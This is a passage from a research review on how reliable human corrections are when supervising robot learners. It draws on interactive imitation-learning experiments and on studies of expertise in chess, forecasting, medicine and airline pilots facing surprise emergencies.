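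Four people with robotics experience taught a Toyota robot to reach a mustard bottle hidden behind other items in a cupboard. Policies trained on ordinary demonstrations succeeded 49% of the time, while policies trained on demonstrations with added disturbances succeeded 79% of the time. With stronger disturbances, the success rate was 72%. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the stronger disturbances may have been too much for the people to handle. Their theory assumes that disturbances don't affect the supervisor's own choices, and they note that this may not hold for humans. They report only the robot's success, so the drop from 79% to 72% could have another cause.

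*RaC* (2025) divides each intervention in two. The operator first returns the robot to a familiar kind of state, then demonstrates the rest of the step from there. This shortens the time spent in unfamiliar states, but it works only if the robot can get back to a familiar one. That is usually possible when a robot is holding a half-folded shirt, but it may not be when a drone is about to hit a tree. *RaC* also advises against asking operators to stage failures for practice, because these may not resemble the failures a trained policy produces.

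Asking an easier question may also help. In *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025), when the robot is uncertain, it shows the teacher its plan, such as where it would grasp. The teacher can approve the plan, replace it, or mark it as correct for a different goal. This reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but the teacher must be able to predict what the plan would do, and the method assumes the teacher's data are high quality.

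### When people step in

When a person decides when to intervene, some learning methods treat doing nothing as approval. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested how reliably it signals approval. Sixty people each watched a robot arm try to place 64 coloured shapes into holes of the same colour, and could grab the arm and redirect it. For half of them, the robot was set to fail in 75% of trials if left alone, and for the other half in 25%. The participants believed that the robot was learning from them, but it followed a fixed plan.

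| | Robot set to fail in 75% of trials | Robot set to fail in 25% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| All trials judged wrongly | about 9% | about 8% |

The overall error rates are almost the same, but the errors are of opposite kinds. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the better robot too much and miss its failures. They suggest that people instead held it to a higher standard, and gave the worse robot the benefit of the doubt until it was too late. People watching the worse robot also had three times as many failures to correct, so the effort of correcting them may have contributed.

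The researchers also varied how the arm moved. Legible motion exaggerates the path so that an observer can tell early where the arm is going. It had no significant effect on how accurately people intervened, though each combination of conditions had only ten people.

Matching colours takes no expertise, so these errors show that a robot's track record can affect people's judgement even in a familiar task. A learner's track record changes as it trains. If the effect carries over to supervising a learner, the same supervisor may miss needed corrections in early rounds and make unnecessary ones later, and a researcher could mistake this for an effect of unfamiliar states.

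Experience affects which problems people notice. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people watched a robot explore an area and took over when they saw fit. Novices relied on obvious signs, such as the robot stopping, while one experienced operator stepped in because the route was inefficient. A robot that moves smoothly in the wrong direction gives novices few such signs.

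The timing of an intervention can be informative. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) found that timing helped a program guess early on where a person was steering the robot arm, although it added little about the exact position they wanted. A late intervention may also just mean that the person wasn't looking. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) accounts for this by modeling a supervisor who, when distracted, reacts only to critical errors or not at all.

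### How good the corrections are

*Q-OIL* (2026) comes closest to measuring the quality of corrections directly. Eight people familiar with remote control of robots supervised a simulated one while it learned three tasks. They tended to step in when it stalled. Relative to the shortest possible solution in each case, every participant's interventions took longer than full demonstrations. *Q-OIL* also compared each corrective action with the one the robot would have taken, using a reference estimate of how good each action was. The person's action was better in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

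The same people performed worse when they took over from the learner than when they started from scratch. Unfamiliar states may be part of the reason, but a person who takes over halfway also has to work out what the robot was doing and get used to the controls in an awkward position. The comparison of single actions is probably also too harsh on the people, because each action's value is estimated as if everything after it would go perfectly, and a stalled robot would not have continued perfectly.

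Corrections from beginners can make a robot worse. In *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 14 people with little or no experience of robot arms corrected a robot as it either scooped almonds into a bag or put a can in a cupboard. When the researchers retrained the almond-scooping policy on these corrections with HG-DAgger, its success rate fell to 0%. Corrections from two of the researchers had brought it to 15% after five rounds.

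Smith and colleagues propose mixing the person's command with the robot's own at every moment, giving the person more weight when they push hard, when the two commands differ, or when the robot is in an unusual state. With this method, the researchers' corrections brought the almond policy to 50%, and the beginners' corrections also improved it. The gap between the groups is hard to interpret because the researchers used a virtual-reality controller and the beginners used a different device. The beginners lacked practice with the robot rather than knowledge of the task, since most people already know how to put a can in a cupboard.

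*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) compares only two operators, on a task of pushing a T-shaped block. The skilled operator needed 99 steps per successful attempt and the unskilled one needed 125. HG-DAgger's results varied considerably with the operator, while the results of a method that also learned from task rewards varied less.

Researchers still disagree about how far to trust human corrections. In *Old Experience, New Lessons*, Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026) combine human corrections with labels generated by later versions of the robot's policy. They train more strictly on the human corrections because they consider these more reliable. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, treats corrections as mixed in quality from the start.

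Even a correction that was right for its situation can teach the robot unwanted behavior. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) reports that policies trained on corrections made after an error often performed recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong. Policies trained on interventions made before the error did this less.

### The missing measurement

None of these experiments measures how the accuracy of a person's answers changes as situations get further from that person's experience. Most report how well the robot did afterwards, which also depends on the learning method. Some measure how far a state is from the robot's training data, as Smith and colleagues did using the arm's joint angles, but they do not record what the supervisor has practised. The choice of supervisors makes this gap in the evidence worse, because they have probably seen more robot failures than almost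 anyone. According to Smith and colleagues, corrections usually come from a few skilled operators, often the researchers themselves.

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) made a similar measurement on an AI teacher. The teacher, a larger language model, took over a smaller model's solutions at successive points, and the paper recorded how often the teacher still reached the right answer. On problems the teacher could usually solve, its success rate fell from 82% to 29% as it took over wrong attempts at later points. When it took over correct attempts, the rate stayed at 93% or above, so the length of the inherited text can't explain the fall.

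The same design would work with people and a simulated robot. Researchers would first record which situations each person had practised. The participants would then take over from the robot at successive points in failing and successful attempts, using the same controls each time. In some late states, no one could prevent failure, and planning software with full knowledge of the simulation could identify those states.

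## Studies of when expertise carries over to new situations

The robot experiments leave open how quickly a person's answers get worse as situations become less familiar. Psychologists have studied a broader version of this question for decades in chess players, doctors, accountants and political forecasters. These people weren't training machines, but their skill in familiar situations is often on record, so a researcher can change the situation and see how much of that skill remains.

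### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, conclude that an intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular, with stable relationships between the cues a person can notice and what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback on outcomes. The two psychologists had expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career showing how often intuitive judgement goes wrong, while much of Gary Klein's work was on fire commanders and other professionals whose quick decisions are often right.

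These conditions follow from their view that intuition is a form of recognition, in which something in the situation calls up a stored memory and the memory supplies the answer. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before blood tests show it, although at first they can't explain how. Researchers who questioned them closely about particular cases identified a range of cues the nurses were using, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A nurse who had treated only adults would presumably have taken those few cues as signs that the baby was not infected, and been fairly confident about it.

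A cue can be valid without making the outcome certain. Poker has valid cues because good bets win more often over time, even though any one of them can lose. No amount of practice produces skill at predicting the future price of a single share, because there are almost no valid cues to learn from. Any public information that predicted the price would already have changed it.

A supervisor in an unfamiliar state has, almost by definition, had no chance to learn about it, but the environment may still be regular. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose heat shielding is unexpectedly damaged. The fire follows the same physics as any other, but the crew has never had a chance to learn how such a building behaves. A pilot whose drone is a metre from a tree trunk is in a similar position.

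Even within one job, people are usually skilled at some tasks and not others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors who are good with hard figures may do much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. In 1992 James Shanteau sorted occupations by how well their experienced members perform, and he put nurses, physicians and auditors on both the good list and the bad one. He also noticed that experts do better when the thing they are judging stays still, so people labelling a moving robot are at a disadvantage even in familiar situations.

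### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

Practice can also make people worse if the feedback they get is misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls learning environments with such feedback wicked, and those with prompt, accurate feedback kind. He gives the example of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a feeling that a certain patient was about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions regularly came true.

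Less dramatic cases are probably more common. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe shop managers who estimate demand from past sales. A manager with unsold stock knows exactly how much was left over, but one who sells out doesn't know how much more customers would have bought. Over time this leads people to underestimate demand, even when they have been taught supply chain basics and have an incentive to be accurate.

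A supervisor who can take over from a robot gets lopsided feedback too. If they hold back and the robot crashes, they learn that they should have stepped in, but if they step in, they never find out whether the robot would have recovered on its own. An unnecessary intervention therefore looks just like one that prevented a crash, which could teach supervisors to intervene too often.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

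Some of the learning algorithms described earlier require people to abstain when a question falls outside their experience, but Kahneman and Klein doubt that people can feel when this happens. An answer based on a crude shortcut comes to mind just as one based on years of practice does, and feels no different. Confidence depends largely on how consistent the information is, whatever its quality, so several unreliable reports that repeat each other can make someone very confident. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

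Klein is more hopeful about some professions. Engineers, weather forecasters and logistics specialists typically refuse to give opinions outside their field, and good doctors notice when a case fits no familiar pattern. Klein and his coauthor reconcile these observations by separating two abilities. Experts can be good at noticing that something is odd, but people in general are bad at telling which of their own intuitions are sound. If that is right, supervisors will abstain when a situation looks strange but answer confidently when an unfamiliar one looks ordinary. On this point, the paper relies more on examples than on measurements.

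Calibration is how well someone's confidence matches their accuracy. Researchers measure it by grouping statements given the same probability and counting how many turn out to be true. If someone is well calibrated, about 90% of the things they call 90% likely happen. Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90% sure of a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. By contrast, when American weather forecasters studied in the 1970s put the chance of rain at 90%, it rained 90% of the time. Experienced bridge players and people who bet on horses are also close to perfectly calibrated. All three groups make many similar judgements and soon find out the results.

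Good calibration does not require much knowledge. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be rainy. People who know a lot about a subject can also be poorly calibrated. In one experiment, information technology professionals and students estimated figures about their field, such as the share of Americans who used online banking in 2001, and gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true figure. The professionals' estimates were closer to the truth, but their ranges were also narrower. In both groups, the ranges contained the true figure less than half the time.

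An expert may answer more accurately than a novice without being any better at judging how likely the answer is to be right. A system that gives extra weight to labels from supervisors who sound sure could therefore easily go wrong, especially if it checked their calibration only in familiar states.

### Changing the task under the expert

The classic experiment on altered tasks uses chess. In the 1940s, Adriaan de Groot showed players a position from a real game for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters did far better than weaker players. William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the test in 1973 and added boards with the pieces placed at random, on which the masters' advantage seemed to vanish. They concluded that masters do better on real positions because they have learned a huge number of common groupings of pieces, called chunks, not because they have better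 memories in general.

Later work corrected the earlier finding about random boards. Gobet and Simon combined 13 chess studies in 1996 and found that stronger players still recalled these boards slightly better. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, extended this to scrambled computer programs, shuffled notes and other material. Experts recalled more than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. In the 28 samples with enough data, the correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished weak results. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in recall associated with expertise, roughly 17% or 8%.

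Sala and Gobet attribute the remaining advantage to the few familiar groupings that occur by chance even on a random board, since someone who knows more groupings will spot more of them. If the same is true of judgement, a supervisor's skill should fade gradually as a situation loses its familiar parts, rather than disappear at some boundary. But these experiments tested only memory for where the pieces stood, which is very different from the ability to choose a good move.

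Small changes to a task can make expertise much less useful, and *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters* (Kilov, 2021) collects examples from several fields. Professional baseball players, who routinely hit balls travelling at over 150 km/h, could not hit the slower, larger ball thrown by Jenny Finch, an Olympic softball champion whose pitching style was new to them. Surgeons with more years of practice or more keyhole operations did no better than less experienced surgeons on a simulator built to imitate such operations. This may be due to a flaw in the simulator rather than a limit of the surgeons' expertise, since other researchers found that simulator scores poorly predicted performance in the clinic.

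The form of a question alone can make experts less accurate. In a study that Larrick and Feiler describe, doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from a written list of everything visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better when they read the list before seeing the photograph, probably because it pointed out features they would have missed. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, although every item on it was accurate. The list apparently interfered with their own way of picking out the relevant features. A person teaching a robot faces a more extreme version of this problem when they have to give corrections as joint torques.

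### Experts under new rules

In 1989, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had expert and novice bridge players play against a computer under altered rules. Kilov writes that any change generally hurt experts more than novices. But Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) write in *Inflexibility of experts* that experts had more trouble than novices with changes to the game's deep structure, while novices had more trouble with changes to its appearance. They also write that the experts still played better than the novices under the new rules.

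An expert's performance can drop more than a novice's and still be better. Suppose a rule change lowers an expert's score from 90 to 70 and a novice's from 50 to 45. The expert has lost four times as many points but still scores 25 points higher. Someone choosing a supervisor should compare the scores after the change, but the 20-point drop should worry anyone who relies on the expert's usual record.

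Experts sometimes do worse than novices in a new situation. *Expertise as mental set* cites a 1991 study in which people read about a new tax law that disallowed certain standard business deductions. Experienced accountants were less likely than novices to apply the law correctly. The right answer directly conflicted with a habit that the novices didn't have.

The evidence for cases like this is weaker than the number of citations suggests. One well-known study found that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water surface in a tilted container, supposedly because of habits from carrying drinks. Bilalić and colleagues point out that a better controlled replication found the opposite. They also argue that a bridge expert playing by new rules is no longer an expert at that game. This is a fair objection to calling experts inflexible, but it offers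 little reassurance about supervisors, because a learning system can change the task without notifying its supervisor.

### When a familiar answer hides a better one

Bilalić and colleagues tested chess players without changing the rules of the game. They showed players a position that White could win in five moves with the smothered mate, a pattern that young players learn early. White could also win in three moves in a less familiar way. The players had unlimited time and were told to find the shortest win. Those who missed the three-move win then saw almost the same position, but with one black bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked and the shorter win still did.

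Many of the chess players missed the shorter win when a smothered mate was also available, but all of them found it when the bishop was moved to rule out the smothered mate. The researchers also showed both solutions to 12 other experts and asked them how many players at each skill level would find the shorter one.

| Players | Number tested | Found the shorter win | Other experts' guess |
|---|---|---|---|
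| Grandmasters | 6 | 100% | – |
| International masters | 6 | 50% | 86% |
| Masters | 11 | 18% | 74% |
| Candidate masters | 11 | 0% | 59% |

Bilalić and colleagues measured how much the familiar pattern had weakened the experts' play by giving club players the version without it. The best club players, rated about three standard deviations below the international masters, found the win 63% of the time, and average club players never found it. In effect, the familiar answer made experts play like people three standard deviations weaker, whom they would normally beat easily.

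The players who missed the shorter win all saw the smothered mate first, then looked for something better for about as long as the players who found it. A later study of eye movements suggests why this search didn't help. In *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) report that the first idea keeps directing a player's attention to the features that fit it, even when the player believes they are looking for alternatives. Telling supervisors to think again may therefore help less than one would hope.

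In a second experiment, players had five minutes to find the best move in ordinary tactical positions. On the four harder problems, international masters and grandmasters together found it 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. On an easier fifth problem, every expert found it. So the effect depends on the player's strength and on how hard the better move is to see.

In a third study, 12 specialists in one line of play saw three related positions. In the first, the standard plan worked. In the second, one piece stood on a different square and the plan failed, as all the specialists knew. In the third, that piece was still on the wrong square, but other changes made the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan in the third position, and none of the other seven players did. Most of those seven had considered the plan but rejected it, applying a correct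 exception they had learned to a position where it no longer held.

Stronger chess players consistently had less trouble with misleading positions, which conflicts with Kilov's broader claim that novices sometimes beat experts in new circumstances. Players below candidate master who tried the first problem with the smothered mate available all missed the shorter win too. Strong humans could already find the better moves in these problems, unlike some of the moves that chess machines have since shown to grandmasters.

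These positions are a hard case for supervision because they look ordinary and the familiar answer works, so nothing prompts the expert to abstain. Outcome feedback would not help much either, since the smothered mate does win the game. The experts who guessed the success rates knew both solutions and still badly underestimated how many of their colleagues would miss the better one. Engineers who already know the right label may likewise overestimate how easy a question is.

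### Extrapolating beyond the range of practice

Experiments on function learning use numbers or lengths, so they give a simple measure of how far a new case is from the ones a person knows, which chess does not. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, had people learn how the length of one bar depended on the length of another. The relationship was linear for some participants and exponential or quadratic for others. All of them practiced with feedback on a limited range of lengths, then had to respond to lengths outside it.

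People's responses went well beyond the practised range and followed the general shape of the curve rather than just repeating the nearest learned answer, but they departed from the curve in systematic ways. Individuals differed a good deal, especially with the quadratic curve. Showing people more distinct examples within the practised range did not change how well they did outside it. In the best-fitting model, people remember individual examples and extend a straight line from the nearest ones.

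Suppose the true rule is to square a number, and someone who extrapolates in a straight line has learned the answers for numbers up to 5. They know that 4 gives 16 and 5 gives 25, so they add 9 for each further step. They answer 34 for 6, when the correct answer is 36, and 70 for 10, when the correct answer is 100. They are right that the answers keep rising, but their error grows from 2 to 30.

Everyone who extrapolates this way errs in the same direction, so averaging their answers would not remove the error. This is consistent with the results for the forest pilots, who could say which way the drone should turn but not by how much. However, the participants in these experiments were beginners with no theory of what linked the two bars. Someone who knows why a relationship holds may extrapolate much better.

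### Forecasters and slow feedback

Forecasting studies test people's judgment where feedback on outcomes arrives late or not at all. Starting in the 1980s, Philip Tetlock asked political and economic experts for probabilities of future events and compared their answers with what happened. Kahneman and Klein write that the experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, while Larrick and Feiler call the experts "only marginally better than novices".

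A poor record like this can mean that the forecasters are bad or that the events are unpredictable. Kahneman and Klein favour the second explanation, arguing that if well-informed people fail so consistently, the task is probably impossible. Their example is that if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would surely have gone very differently, but nobody can say how.

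Comparing professionals with other methods that use the same information can help show whether errors come from the cases or from the professionals. In psychology and medicine, simple formulas often do better than professionals. A review of 136 studies found that mechanical prediction beat professional judgement in 63, did about equally well in 65, and did worse in 8. The formulas were often wrong too, so much of the difficulty came from the cases themselves, but some came from the professionals.

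In 1970, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a statistical model of each clinician from that clinician's judgements alone. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The models had no information that the clinicians lacked, so their advantage must have come from applying the same weights every time, which the clinicians did not do. An imitation learner can outperform its supervisor for the same reason, as long as the supervisor's errors are random.

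Political forecasts can be more accurate than Tetlock's early results suggested. In later tournaments, he and his colleagues identified "superforecasters", people who were reliably more accurate than others on questions that mostly resolved within about a year. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes in national borders. So expertise can help even over long periods, but only on some topics, and it isn't obvious beforehand which ones.

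Forecasts of AI progress test people on a subject that changes unusually fast. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) scored predictions that superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022. Four questions were about AI: the best scores on three benchmarks by mid-2025, and whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Across all the questions that could be scored, on AI and other topics, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

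Both groups were wrong in the same direction on all four outcomes, which suggests a systematic error. But the outcomes probably had a common cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are weaker evidence than four independent mistakes would be. Assigning them low probabilities also does not prove bad judgement, because unlikely things do happen. Still, the people chosen for their forecasting record did worse here than the subject experts, possibly because they expected little change, which is a good habit for most political questions.

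These records have little bearing on someone steering a drone, because that person can see the state they are judging and could learn the result within seconds. The records are more relevant to a person who must approve a plan whose effects will take years to appear.

### How expertise can carry over

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, but people can also reason their way to an answer. In 1986, Hatano and Inagaki described two kinds of expert. Routine experts are fast and accurate on familiar problems. Adaptive experts also understand why their methods work, so they can change them when the problem changes. For example, a cook who knows what egg does in a cake has some idea of what to use instead, while a cook who has only memorised the recipe does not.

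Physics experts sort problems by the principle involved, such as conservation of momentum, while beginners sort them by whether the drawing shows a slope. According to Larrick and Feiler, kidney specialists draw on basic science more than medical students do when symptoms are confusing. The fire commanders Klein studied usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. These studies describe how experts think, but they don't show how often experts are right in situations that are new to them. The third chess experiment, with grandmasters, is better evidence because the researchers knew the right answer.

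Reasoning takes time and effort, and people skip it even when it would be easy. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. A few seconds of checking would show that this makes the total $1.20, yet about half of the students at Harvard, Princeton and MIT give that answer. A drone pilot has no time to check, but someone reviewing a computer program usually does and can also run the program.

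Some general skills transfer. Short lessons on why large samples are more reliable than small ones improved people's reasoning about various everyday problems. A month after lessons on costs and benefits, the training still affected decisions unlike those used in the teaching. Larrick and Feiler think that such training helps people structure a problem and gather evidence, but that people without knowledge of the field still can't tell which facts matter.

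People can also learn from situations that only others have experienced. Medical students study treatments tested on thousands of patients before they meet any of their own, and flight simulators let pilots practise at least some emergencies they have never had. A state that is new to one supervisor may be familiar to others in the profession, in which case training or a colleague can supply the missing knowledge. This stops working when a learner reaches states that nobody has seen.

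Telling experts that something is new may also help. In a 2002 study of consumers reading about a new allergy medicine, those who already knew a lot about the subject learned less than those who knew little, apparently because they assumed they had nothing to learn. When a cue marked the information as new, the knowledgeable group paid attention and learned more than the others. A system could give its supervisor a similar warning, but it would have to identify what is new to that person.

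## Simulator studies of pilots facing unexpected emergencies

Airline pilots are a strong test of how well experts perform in unfamiliar situations. Airlines select and train them carefully and examine them regularly. Many emergencies have a set procedure, so researchers can compare what a pilot did with what the pilot should have done. Researchers also know which emergencies pilots practise, whereas there was no such record for the supervisors in the robot experiments. In a simulator, researchers can stage the same emergency in a familiar or new form.

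Pilots practise a fairly fixed set of emergencies. AOPA, an American pilots' association, lists engine failures during take-off, approaches on one engine and recoveries from wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) among the traditional exercises. In 2013 the Flight Safety Foundation noted that recent accidents had mostly involved other, highly unusual events that surprised or overwhelmed the crew.

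### The same emergency in a new form

In a study published in 2013, the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* lists the three emergencies they used: wind shear close to the ground, an engine failure on take-off and an aerodynamic stall. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot has to push the nose down to recover.

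*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the society that publishes the journal, reports that all 18 pilots responded correctly to every emergency presented just as in training. When the same emergencies came in unfamiliar forms, the pilots took longer to respond and often struggled or made critical errors.

The perfect score in the familiar version may overstate the pilots' ability, because in a routine drill they know what is coming and only have to carry out the procedure. In the new version they also had to recognise which emergency they were in, a skill that Geven believes people have to learn separately.

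Clewley and Nixon (2020), in *Penguins, Birds, and Pilot Knowledge*, compare recognising an emergency to recognising a bird. People identify a robin as a bird more easily than a penguin because a robin is more typical. Similarly, a pilot who has only met the typical version of an emergency may fail to recognise an unusual one. They asked pilots at a European short-haul airline to rate how typical various events were of their kind, from 1 to 9. Among fuel problems, a minor imbalance between the tanks scored 6.5 and a fuel leak only 1.9. Only 6% of the pilots said they knew about fuel problems mainly from everyday flying, while 46% named the simulator. Many of them may therefore have to rely on a few staged examples. But the pilots rated written descriptions, so the ratings only suggest where recognition might fail.

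Some evidence also comes from real flights. In 2009 an Air France Airbus crashed into the Atlantic after its crew failed to recognise that the airspeed readings were unreliable and that the aircraft had stalled. Clewley and Nixon count this crash and the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents as failures of recognition. They cite the official report on the Air France crash, which describes 13 other crews who had met a similar airspeed fault. At least nine of those crews misdiagnosed the fault or didn't diagnose it at all, and none appeared to use the right procedure.

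### The same stall, expected and unexpected

The 747 experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show why the pilots did worse. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) set out to isolate the effect of surprise, which they define as a mismatch between what a person expects and what they observe. Startle, by contrast, is a physical reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, and either can occur without the other.

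The participants were twenty airline pilots with an average of about 7,000 flying hours. The researchers explained the stall recovery procedure recommended by the US aviation regulator and had each pilot practise recovering from eight upsets, four of them stalls. The pilots repeated the last stall until they recovered correctly.

Each pilot then flew one more stall scenario twice, once expecting the stall and once by surprise, in an order that varied between pilots. Both times, a strong tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, while the simulator adjusted the trim (a setting that holds the nose at a given angle) to push the nose up without the pilots' knowledge. In the expected version, the pilots knew the stall would come when they passed a landmark. In the surprise version, they believed the stall exercises were over and an experiment on sensory illusions had begun. Just before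 the landmark, the researchers asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale next to the throttles, and the stall began while they were looking away from the instruments.

Landman and colleagues scored each recovery from the flight data on four criteria.

| Criterion | Met in the expected stall | Met in the surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle before using the other controls | 55% | 30% |
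| Began by pushing the nose down, without strong roll or rudder inputs | 80% | 30% |
| Pushed down promptly and for long enough to avoid further stall warnings | 50% | 25% |
| Used the trim to help lower the nose | 45% | 15% |

Fourteen of the 20 pilots met fewer criteria when surprised, and none met more. The average number of criteria met fell from 2.3 to 1.0. The time to the first response rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, although some of that delay probably came from the pilots looking away.

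All 20 pilots still recovered without a dramatic loss of height, so a study that counted only successful recoveries would have found no difference between the expected and surprise stalls. The difference would matter to an engineer who used the pilots' first control inputs as training labels. Of the 20 labels from the expected stall, 16 would have met the criterion, compared with only 6 of the 20 from the surprise stall.

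Landman and colleagues attribute the drop to the need for reframing. A frame is the body of linked knowledge and procedures through which a person interprets a situation. A pilot who expects an illusion may take a strange sensation for part of the illusion. To remember the stall procedure, the pilot first has to notice that the readings don't fit the current frame and replace it with a better one, which takes time and effort. One pilot reported having had a different "mental image" of the task and said they "had to switch". Pilots who expected the stall had already done this before it happened.

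Stress is a less likely explanation, because neither the pilots' anxiety ratings nor the rise in their heart rate differed significantly between the two versions. The pilots did rate their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 in the surprise version and 1.4 in the other, and they were also more startled.

The stall was equally familiar in both versions, since the pilots had practised stalls earlier in the same session. People can evidently lose much of their skill at handling a familiar situation if they don't realise they are in it. The same effect may partly explain why people did worse when they took over from a robot halfway than when they started from scratch. The experiment does not show how pilots would do in a situation for which they have no suitable frame.

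These pilots were also not fully proficient in the procedure. They met only a little over half of the criteria even in the expected stall. In one scenario in *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, fewer than a quarter of airline pilots strictly followed the recovery procedure from their briefing. Landman and colleagues accept that full proficiency might make pilots resistant to surprise.

### Varied practice

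If pilots struggle because they have practised each emergency in only one form, more varied practice should help. Researchers at Delft University of Technology tested this in 2018. Twenty airline pilots each flew 14 practice runs with engine or rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them.

Ten of the pilots knew in advance what would fail and faced the same failure several times in a row. The other ten faced failures in mixed order, and the timing, wind and other details changed between runs. They flew the runs in pairs. Before the first run of each pair, they knew only that something would go wrong, and before the second they learned what it was.

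All 20 pilots then faced a surprise that combined problems they had practised separately. The right engine lost power during take-off, the rudder later lost most of its effect, and the pilot had to fly a circuit and land. The main danger was flying too slowly with high power on the good engine, which would make the aircraft roll uncontrollably. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the others in the predictable group lost control in the air. Three pilots in that group reacted to the roll by adding power, which made it worse.

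Varied practice gave no significant benefit in another test, in which the airspeed indicator gradually became inaccurate, a failure neither group had practised. The training seems to have taught pilots how uneven engine power affects an aircraft rather than how to handle surprises in general. To prepare supervisors this way, a trainer would have to know in advance which principles they will need.

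The pilots with varied practice had taken longer to identify the failures during training. Anyone choosing supervisors by their training results could have picked the wrong group. The final test came right after the practice, so it does not show how long the advantage lasts.

### Training pilots to manage the surprise

Pilots can also be taught a routine for the moment of surprise. In *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020) note that pilots had rated an earlier routine 8.3 out of 10 on average, but that nobody had published data on whether such routines improved decisions. They designed a routine called COOL, in which the pilot calms down with a deep breath, observes and calls out the basic readings, outlines what the problem might be, and leads by making a plan and carrying it out.

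Twelve airline pilots learned the routine and 12 others did not. Both groups then flew four scenarios with startling or surprising faults. The trained pilots met 60% of the criteria for good decisions, such as adding height as a safety margin, while the untrained pilots met 34%. But the trained pilots did worse on immediate actions to keep the aircraft under control, meeting 55% of the criteria compared with 78% for the untrained pilots. The routine may have distracted them. In one scenario, eight trained pilots had an upset and a usable recording, and five of them began calling out readings before they had recovered, despite instructions to fly the aircraft first. They may have been too eager to use a routine they knew was being tested.

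The routine did not improve diagnosis. Both groups met exactly half of the criteria. In the hardest scenario, cargo broke loose on take-off and slid towards the tail with a loud scraping noise, which forced the nose up. None of the 24 pilots worked this out, even though the researchers asked for the cause after the flight, when the pilots no longer had to control the aircraft. Twenty-one of them blamed the elevator (the control surface that raises and lowers the nose) or the trim, so a majority vote would have produced the wrong answer. The other three, all from the trained group, said they didn't know. However, a faulty elevator could produce similar symptoms, and a pilot could still make sensible decisions without knowing the cause.

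The way pilots enter a practice stall seems to matter less. In *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, Landman, Mol and colleagues had 20 pilots fly into stalls, past successive warnings, before recovering. Another 20 started from a paused simulation and had to recover as soon as it resumed. In a surprise stall afterwards, the two groups responded about equally quickly and steadily. Those who had flown into the stalls pushed the nose down less aggressively than they had before training, but felt more time pressure than the other group. They were also slightly better at recognising stalls, though that difference fell just short of significance. With no untrained group, the experiment can't show how much either kind of training helped.

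### Supervisors with more time

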